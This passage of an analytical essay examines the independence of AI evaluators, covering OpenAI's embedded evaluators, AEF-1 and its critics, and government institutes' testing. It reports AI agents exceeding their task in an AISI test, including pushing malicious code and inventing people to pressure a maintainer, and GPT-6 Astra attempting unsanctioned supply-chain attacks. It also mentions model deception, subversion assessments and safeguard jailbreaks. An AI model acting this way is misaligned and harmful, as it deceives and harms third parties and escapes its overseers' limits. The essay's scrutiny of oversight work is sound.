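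Mother Jones added that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams, and that the terms varied widely between evaluators. A company has to vet people before giving them access to its models, but it could also use the right to reject individuals to keep out a stubborn critic, and outsiders would probably never find out.

Some of the evaluators accept that the access falls short. Transluce said its pilot was not comparable to employee-level access, and EconoTimes reported that Apollo had said the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo still called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Korbak was harsher, calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

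OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could use a process to get statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

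OpenAI had proposals to work from, although there is no agreed standard. Apollo had published its case for employee-equivalent access in September. In October METR wrote that independent experiments would ideally be run with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Altman had also set a standard himself, and he did not say that it depended on the industry first agreeing on one.

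A gradual start is easier to defend because OpenAI has never had four outside teams working in its systems at once, and an early leak could end the experiment. If the narrow access is a trial, OpenAI could say what would lead it to widen that access and by when. TheZvi was glad the programme existed at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, and hoped it would lead to what Altman had promised.

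### Goodfire as evaluator and technical helper

Goodfire's agreement differs from the others because OpenAI's own researchers are the primary audience for its work. They will use what it finds to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some findings. TheZvi thought this looked a lot like contract work.

The work could still be valuable. A model may write harmless-looking reasoning while its internal activity shows something else, and an evaluator that reads only transcripts would miss this. If Goodfire finds a problem during a training run, OpenAI can fix it before the model is finished, which is better than learning about it from a later report.

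Goodfire's advisory role becomes a problem when it reports publicly on how well the model turned out. For example, its tools might show that a training run is teaching a model to deceive, and OpenAI might make a change that Goodfire suggests. If Goodfire then reports that the model no longer deceives people, it is partly assessing its own advice. It may also have no easy way to notice deception that its tools cannot detect, because it relied on the same tools for the repair.

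Goodfire's assessment would count as first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions if Goodfire acts on OpenAI's behalf and under its control. Readers can't learn much about whether it does from the phrase "deep access". Calling Goodfire a technical partner and asking another evaluator to check the results would avoid most of the confusion.

Goodfire also has a possible financial tie to OpenAI. TheZvi relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down because it thought it could do more good if it didn't sell. Refusing that much money is decent evidence that Goodfire's leaders value their independence. But its owners now know that OpenAI might pay a great deal for the company, and a very critical public report could make a second offer less likely.

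### The dispute in December

By early December, staff at Apollo and OpenAI had disagreed publicly about how much access the programme gave evaluators. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI took the whole assignment to cover "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

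Chen and Meinke may partly have been talking about different things, since Chen was describing the start of the work and Meinke the limits of the whole assessment. OpenAI had announced a two-stage assessment, so it could still widen Apollo's access for the second stage. Infobae noted that neither side had publicly identified a specific request OpenAI had refused, which makes it hard for an outsider to say who is right.

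If Meinke is right, though, Apollo cannot do what OpenAI announced. Records from one part of one model's training might support a finding about whether that part rewarded subversion. They could not show whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, and they would provide little evidence about other models. Researchers at Nightingale expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

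Chen also said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the talks were still open. But OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work, and a complaint made during the pilot, unlike one in the final report, can still lead to better access. Apollo may be trying to get better evidence by pointing out the gaps, as the Hugging Face investigators did in their drafts, though Apollo is doing so publicly and at some risk of not being invited back.

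Infobae found no date for Apollo's final report. If Apollo reaches no conclusion in that report, readers could easily think it found no problem. Apollo can guard against this by listing the records it needed for each of the four claims and whether OpenAI supplied them.

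## The evaluators' own rules and the dispute over their funding

OpenAI answered critics of its embedded programme by saying that no standards yet existed for such work. Nobody had agreed on any, but evaluators had been drafting their own rules since at least 2025. The most detailed come from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of the four evaluators at OpenAI.

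These rules became more important in September 2026, when executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. Evaluators had no uniform set of rules, so a company could pick an evaluator, set the terms and call the result independent.

### OpenAI's money behind FrontierMath

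A dispute in January 2025 had already shown what can go wrong when readers do not know who paid for a test. Two months earlier, the research nonprofit Epoch AI had released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch updated its paper at around the same time to credit OpenAI's support. In January a LessWrong user complained that this disclosure had come very late, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

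OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. But a company can benefit from having the answers without training on them, for example by using the problems to decide which version of a model to announce.

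Epoch then published more about the arrangement, including that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would see their work. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the result does not prove that OpenAI cheated.

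If readers had known about the funding in December, they would have had good reason to wait for a test on problems that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch could provide such a test with the 50 problems it had held back. Epoch could not have disclosed the funding on time without breaking its contract, so an evaluator that wants to be open about its ties has to secure the right to disclose them before it signs.

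### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Transluce's invitation to the forum's launch in San Diego, *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency. Some evaluators therefore helped write the rules they now apply to themselves, much as accountants' institutes write codes for their own members.

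*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a hostile review by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), quotes the standard's main clauses on independence. Section 2.2, on control, reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." An evaluator that the developer (the "system provider") owns or runs cannot truthfully make this statement.

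AEF-1 is more lenient about other ties, which evaluators mainly have to disclose. Section 2.4 requires them to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist at the end breaks this duty into specific questions, such as whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Evaluators must also disclose shareholdings, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.

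Relying on disclosure makes some sense in a field this small. Disclosure would also have helped with FrontierMath, since OpenAI's funding became a potential conflict of interest once Epoch's benchmark was used to judge OpenAI's models.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which METR filled in the checklist, gives some idea of how much developer review AEF-1 allows in practice. Companies could redact evidence, comment on a draft and drop out early without public notice, but they could not block the conclusions. The forum has since cited the report as an early use of its standard, so the forum's leaders evidently did not think these terms too weak.

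The forum also cites the principles of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. But by October 2026 SecureBio was doing a review for Anthropic that it could publish only with the company's approval, and adopting good principles had not given it the bargaining power to get better terms.

### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

The forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who all signed in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

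1. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be free to publish where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
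3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish both findings and evidence, after a limited redaction process.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

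The redaction process in the third condition has a time limit, so a company could not hold up a report indefinitely by raising one objection after another. Companies may use the process only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI had a much broader right in the Hugging Face inquiry, where it could remove any non-public information.

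But the signatories did not propose a number of days or name anyone to settle disagreements. OpenAI also cited intellectual property as the reason for most of the redactions that METR described after the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI could argue that it had a critical interest in each of them, so the word "critical" would only help if someone other than the developer could decide what it meant.

The right to speak to the board partly makes up for this. If a developer removes the evidence for a damaging finding from the public report, the evaluators could still show it to directors, who have the authority to order changes and could not later claim that nobody had told them.

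A developer can also influence a report through the evaluators' notes, which the five conditions do not mention. Charnock and colleagues list rules on storing, reviewing and deleting notes among the security terms a contract might contain. They warn that too much developer control over notes or records could undermine the assessment. A company that can read an evaluator's notes every evening can in effect review the findings before the report is drafted.

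The fourth condition includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits, along with funding that would continue even if the findings were unflattering. It does not specifically include continued access. A developer that dislikes a report doesn't need to sue, because it can choose another evaluator next time. METR takes no payment from developers, so secure funding would not protect it from being replaced. The condition also protects only the evaluators. The employees who talk to them may have more to lose, as OpenAI's three dismissals the following month suggested.

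Several signatories, including the chief executives of the AI safety research groups Transluce and FAR.AI, run organisations that could gain from these conditions. The ban on other significant business would probably disqualify Accenture and leave more of the work for nonprofits. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic shows why the ban is still a good idea, but the forum's members have their own stake in how independence is defined.

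### Stricter rules on jobs and payment

Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* eight months before the open letter, and some of the same people worked on both. The paper's authors include Stosz, several METR employees and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, though most authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. The table compares the two documents with METR's own practice.

| | AI Evaluator Forum letter | Brundage and colleagues | METR |
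|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer | Allowed if it does not depend on findings | Allowed on the same condition, but other models urgently needed | Refused for risk assessments; free model access accepted |
| Moves between developer and evaluator | General duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts | Cooling-off periods in both directions | Mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
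| Developer's influence on the text | Time-limited redaction on five grounds | Correction of factual errors; redacted versions for the public | Depends on the contract |
| Unredacted findings | Evaluators may speak directly to the board | Full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators | Depends on the contract |

Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. If every auditor insisted on the same right to publish, a developer would gain nothing by looking for one that would accept less. In late 2026, however, terms varied. Anthropic had three tiers of publication rights, and OpenAI had agreed a different scope and different access with each of its four evaluators.

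Their paper also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how far to trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the first level as the best of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible.

These levels would show a kind of dependence that conflict-of-interest forms don't cover. An auditor with no financial ties may still have to take the developer's word for most of the facts, as METR did when it assumed that OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were true. Readers would see this more clearly from a low assurance level on the first page than from a footnote.

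To enforce all this, the authors propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an audit firm's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. AEF-1 has no comparable enforcer, and evaluators complete the checklist themselves. The open letter's signatories acknowledged that conditions like theirs still needed to be codified and enforced.

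The paper does not settle the question of payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends one option, a common fund that all the frontier companies pay into.

### Who pays for METR

METR relies on philanthropy instead. It lists as supporters the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from the AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. Having many donors itself protects METR, because losing one of them would do it less harm.

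METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and donations made at their direction. By contrast, AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, has accepted money from employees at leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage presented this as a point in AVERI's favour, describing the donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

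He may well be right about their motives. But employees of these companies often own shares in them, so a donor can want accountability and also stand to lose money from a damaging audit. Under its rule, METR doesn't have to work out which motive is stronger, but it gives up money from some of the people who best understand why its work is needed.

METR's acceptance of free model access is harder to assess. METR could hardly test a developer's unreleased model without access to it, so that access is not much of a gift. But METR also uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for its general research and engineering. Tokens are the units of text by which companies measure the use of their models. If an evaluator used tokens at the rate the Hugging Face investigators did, losing its free access might force it to give up projects unrelated to the company that withdrew it.

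This is still a weaker tie than a fee, because several companies provide tokens and METR could raise money to replace some of those tokens. Readers could judge the tie better if they knew how much each company's tokens were worth compared with METR's income from donations. The open letter's rule on payments would not require this disclosure, because it only prohibits rewards that depend on the findings.

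Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff are to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. This closely resembles the SEC's test of what a reasonable investor would conclude, except that METR itself decides what the outsider would think.

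The policy has to work alongside strict confidentiality rules. METR treats its funding and its relationships with AI companies as potentially sensitive. Staff should not comment on a company based on non-public information. METR also warns them against confirming that they lack access to something, since this could help an outsider work out what they do have. That precaution is sensible in casual conversation, but readers of a published assessment need to know exactly what the evaluators could not see.

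### Bak-Coleman's case against the forum

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), Bak-Coleman argued that the forum's twelve member organisations were too close to the AI industry to call themselves independent. By his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He published an interactive map of these connections.

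One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are among METR's donors. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Dattani co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, which The Decoder lists as one of AVERI's funders.

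These examples support different complaints. Hedley's former job is a tie to a developer. Dattani's roles mostly connect evaluators with each other, which would not give METR a reason to be lenient with OpenAI. Those roles could still make evaluators reluctant to criticise one another, which matters because nobody else checks their work.

Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine the same structure with oil companies in place of AI companies, and also mentioned tobacco and pharmaceuticals. The comparison is unsettling, but it overlooks the difference between a company and its investors. Philip Morris itself funded the tobacco foundation he had in mind. METR takes no money from AI companies, and an investor who gives to METR is not necessarily acting for a company they hold shares in.

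He expected to hear that some of the billionaires had moved their shares into charities and that former employees had sold theirs. He answered that individual intentions did not matter, because the public would judge the structure. His argument is fair as a point about the appearance of independence, but it does not show that any evaluator has changed a finding to suit a donor. Donors who worry about catastrophic risk might prefer evaluators to find more danger, so the direction of any bias is also uncertain.

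People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it, and his second article in December was harsher than the first. It begins with an invented story in which a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and leaves to found an evaluator. Their father invests in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job with a much higher salary. He also worries that the company might not invite him back, so he writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claimed that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

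Bak-Coleman is right that the wording of the employment question leaves out past and future jobs. Someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has an offer to start next month, can truthfully answer that they do not "simultaneously work" there. He pointed out that scientific journals usually ask about a longer period, which is 48 months at *PNAS*. Brundage and colleagues had recommended cooling-off periods in both directions, so people close to the forum knew about the problem.

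He gave three real examples:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company. METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

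The third is the most serious, because the evaluator could still gain or lose a job. METR published this assessment on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

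It is unclear which way a job candidate would have wanted to push that result. Faster progress might please investors, but it would alarm people who think AI is already advancing too quickly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR appears to have disclosed them even though the checklist did not prompt it to. METR's policy of disclosing conflicts it cannot remove worked better here than AEF-1's specific question. The general duty in section 2.4 arguably covers job talks too, since they are an obvious potential conflict. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and a less careful evaluator could answer "No" without mentioning the talks. It would be easy to add job offers and the previous few years to the question.

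Disclosure may not be enough, though, when an evaluator is discussing a job with a company. The evaluator could leave the project until the talks end. METR would lose one person for a while, but readers would not have to guess how much that person influenced the result.

Section 2.2 prohibits a developer from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but does not prohibit the developer's rivals from doing so. OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and the evaluator would only have to disclose any shares OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman gave the example of Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now works inside OpenAI. He acknowledged that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire.

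The open letter closes most of this gap, because its signatories oppose ownership or governance by any frontier AI company. It is less clear whether they would object to a small investment like this one. Bak-Coleman recommends a stricter rule as a model, the one American heart associations use for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that those ties affect.

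AEF-1 refers to shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. An adult sister is none of these, so the sister in Bak-Coleman's story seems to fall outside this wording, though the general duty to disclose potential conflicts could still cover her. This gap probably matters more in AI than in larger fields because so many of the people who build the models know the people who test them. But a rule that covered every friend and former colleague would produce disclosures so long that readers would struggle to find the relationships that mattered. METR's question about what would reduce a reasonable outsider's trust is a better way to decide which friendships to report.

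Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's stricter rule does not solve this, because it excludes donors who work at frontier companies but not outside investors. METR publishes the names of many donors, but readers can't tell from the names which donors have such stakes.

A donor usually has less direct influence over a report than a developer, which may see the draft and decide whether the evaluator gets access in future. But a very large donor might influence a report without seeing a draft, if the evaluator already knew what would upset them. Evaluators could ask their largest donors whether they hold substantial stakes in any company under assessment, and publish the answers. That would be less intrusive than asking every donor, and would cover the donations whose loss would hurt the evaluator.

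Another objection is that an evaluator may soften its report in order to be invited back, which no checklist can prevent. METR acknowledged this kind of pressure in the Frontier Risk Report, which the forum cites as an early use of AEF-1. An evaluator can therefore follow the standard and disclose its conflicts but still feel the pressure. To remove it, a developer would have to guarantee access for several years regardless of the evaluator's findings, or let someone else choose who gets access.

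## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's technology ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Both test leading models, often before release. Taxpayers fund them, so they do not depend on developers' fees or donations. However, developers still decide whether to give them access to a model, and politicians set their goals.

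### Public money and voluntary access

A developer that dislikes a report cannot punish AISI or CAISI by withholding payment. AISI itself funds work in the field. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects to receive grants from an alignment research fund, which had grown to £27m with help from new partners.

The institutes' access to models is less secure. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, though the European Union's AI Office can. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, eight large developers agreed to let the British institute check their models before launch, but The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the institute then had trouble getting access.

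Cooperation has since improved considerably. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the models it uses to monitor for misuse, and switched off selected protections so that AISI could test the others separately. No outsider could get all this without the company's help, so AISI could lose valuable access if the relationship deteriorated.

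AISI also relies on developers to supply the right version of a model. After publishing its first results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version and published new results. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability. AISI's first post may have been accurate about the version it had, but it understated what Anthropic's latest version could do.

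The institutes can test open-weight models without asking the developer, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 they jointly assessed one such model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber capability.

OpenAI's post on the agreements describes access in detail but does not give their terms on confidentiality or publication. Developers have published some of the institutes' findings, and the institutes have published others. How much readers learn has depended partly on who wrote the account.

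### Direction by politicians

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) announced that President Trump had tasked CAISI with collaborating with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks. This job gives CAISI good reason to look hard for flaws, but less reason to publicly embarrass the developers it works with.

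The same instruction could affect how CAISI treats foreign models. A government that wants to protect American AI would welcome the finding that Kimi K3 trails American models, and CAISI would probably have found the opposite result more awkward to announce. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and AISI's part in the work is some reassurance.

Politicians also choose who runs the institute. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) relayed a report that Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had been in line to direct CAISI until the Commerce Department changed its mind during his onboarding. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, was reportedly to take the job instead. Burns's past employers could have been a fair reason for concern, but anyone who leads CAISI now knows that the department can reverse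 itself late in the process. NIST staff may also remember that in 1953 the department briefly forced out the head of NIST's predecessor over tests of a battery additive, AD-X2.

Political pressure need not favour the developer. When Transformer published its report, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so CAISI was working with a company that another part of the government was in a dispute with. Some officials might have wanted a harsh report on Anthropic, while others might have wanted a quiet one because the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview. Nothing in Transformer's account suggests that anyone asked CAISI to change a finding.

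British ministers renamed AISI in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The change suggested a turn towards crime and national defence, but AISI has continued to publish research on flattery by chatbots, political persuasion and whether models would sabotage safety research. Its publications do not show whether ministers have steered it away from other topics.

### Private disclosure and ChatGPT Agent

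In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system was built, and it later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two new security flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then it combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

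This is the strongest case for letting a developer see findings first. People were already using the product, only OpenAI could fix it, and a public report on the first day would have helped attackers more than users. Sharing the findings first did not require giving OpenAI any power over what CAISI later published.

OpenAI nevertheless wrote the public account, a post published on 12 September that gave the success rate and the speed of the repair. NIST published a three-paragraph notice that referred readers to the companies' websites for details, and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did much the same for the British institute's work.

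OpenAI is fairly candid in its account, admitting that a government team got through several layers of its defences, but it does not mention any test by CAISI to confirm that the repair worked. Once OpenAI had described the flaws, NIST could have published at least as much without helping an attacker, and readers would have had the government team's judgement of how serious the flaws were.

A weakness in a model's safeguards usually takes longer to fix than a software bug. From May 2025 AISI searched for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, meeting OpenAI's staff roughly once a week. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards and AISI would try again. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing its enforcement or the training of its classifiers (models that flag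 dangerous content).

This kind of repair has no obvious end point, so an evaluator that promises to stay silent until it is finished may never publish its findings. Researchers who find software flaws often set a deadline after which they will publish. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such practices could work for AI safeguards. OpenAI's post mentions no deadline for either institute.

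An evaluator that works with a developer for months can also end up partly judging its own advice. OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. That may well be true, but AISI had advised on those safeguards. Public funding does not prevent this problem, which Goodfire could also face at OpenAI.

### GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards

AISI tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April 2026. The institute measured how well the model could hack and, separately, whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop people from using that ability.

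The hacking results made the safeguards more important. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, GPT-5.5 solved about 90 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks when given five attempts at each. In one of ten tries, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of requests. It worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI learned of this before the public did and updated its safeguards several times. The version AISI received had a configuration problem, so OpenAI released the model without AISI having verified the final configuration.

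OpenAI wrote this account too, in one paragraph of the system card. It disclosed the jailbreak, the six hours and the missing check. It rightly kept the method private, but did not explain what had gone wrong with the configuration or why it had not supplied a corrected version before launch. AISI also published a post on GPT-5.5, and the post's summary was about the model's hacking ability.

In the next section of the card, OpenAI wrote that its final safeguards had blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns", referring to tests by outside experts other than AISI. The statement does not show that OpenAI had fixed the weakness AISI found.

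In Transformer's article, Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI could also monitor accounts for misuse and ban them. But he complained that a company had no obligation to listen to a government evaluator or wait for it.

This seems right to me as a description of the arrangement, whatever the truth about GPT-5.5.

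The configuration problem may have been an honest mistake, and retesting a known jailbreak should not take long. But AISI had no power to demand a working version or a few more days, so the failed check had no effect on the release date.

### AISI's reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models

AISI discovered its next unfavourable results on its own systems. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test environment, and it shut down the tests within about an hour of discovering the cause. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, disclosed that AI agents working on a hacking challenge had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations.

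AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs it found 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the totals are a poor guide to which company's model is safer.

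AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing. GitHub could remove what the agent had left behind and help warn the users the agent had contacted, so the reason for the early notice was the same as with ChatGPT Agent. AISI also wrote that it was working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, but it did not say whether either company had seen a draft.

This time the institute wrote the public account and named both developers. It already had the records of what the agents had done, whereas METR and Redwood could read OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only on the company's premises.

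But AISI was also reporting on its own mistakes. It admitted that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, asked developers to turn off their cyber filters, and had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. It also admitted that a faulty prompt in some runs had made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent exceeded its task, and that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

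AISI added that the faulty prompts did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. This finding is important evidence about the models, but it also takes some of the blame off AISI, so an outside check would be valuable. AISI said it intended to have METR, which it helps fund, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still discussing its scope.

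On 28 September AISI published another unfavourable finding, this time from simulations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI mentioned the attacks in the headline of its post.

OpenAI had published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, more than three weeks earlier. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on a security company's blog, Gooding wrote that independent tests had revealed scope violations and gaps in monitoring. AISI gave its finding its own post and headline, which made it much easier to notice than a paragraph in a long system card would have been.

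### What the international network recommends

AISI and CAISI belong to a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members agreed on being open about methods and uncertainty, but had not settled what evaluators should share or withhold.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department, ISED, sets out the Canadian institute's proposal that evaluators be as open as possible by default. Under the proposal, evaluators should explain a test's purpose and method, the exact version and settings of the model, and the limits of the result. They should also disclose their relationship with the developer.

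The post recommends withholding from the public dangerous content in test questions, attack methods that would help criminals, and test sets that developers might train on. It says that the public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to repair it.

By this standard, CAISI was right to give OpenAI the details of the ChatGPT Agent flaws and withhold them from the public. The advice does not justify letting a developer control the conclusions, because a statement that safeguards failed, or that nobody could verify them, rarely helps an attacker. It does not cover whether a developer should see a draft or how long an evaluator should wait for a fix.

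This was one member's view. The first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is narrower. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July. The guidance covers only automatically graded tests of models and leaves out safeguard testing and tests of AI agents, so it offers little direct help with cases like ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5.5's safeguards or the July incident.

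Two of its recommendations would still help: recording whether safeguards were on or off during a test, and preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments and prepare draft reports before they start work on the model. A developer would find it harder to bargain over the wording if the evaluator had already decided how to describe a failure.

Sharing within the network is also difficult because a developer may be willing to trust one government with its secrets but not ten. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Such clear limits might make developers more willing to grant access.

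### Public or private evaluators

There is a strong case for having public institutes do dangerous testing. They can draw on national security expertise, and a government is better suited than a small nonprofit to hold a method for bypassing biological safeguards. Unlike Accenture, they also don't have to win business from the companies they test. Nor can a developer buy them, whereas OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire.

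Private evaluators are better placed than public institutes to assess a model when the government has a stake in the result. A nonprofit can criticise a model that the intelligence services use, or a company that a minister wants to attract, without risking its director's job. It can also examine a public institute's mistakes, as AISI wants METR to do.

Having both government institutes and non-governmental auditors is safer than relying on either alone, since a minister who silenced AISI would not also silence METR. It helps less against a developer, which can refuse access to both. A legal right of access would address such refusals, but it would not stop politicians from interfering.

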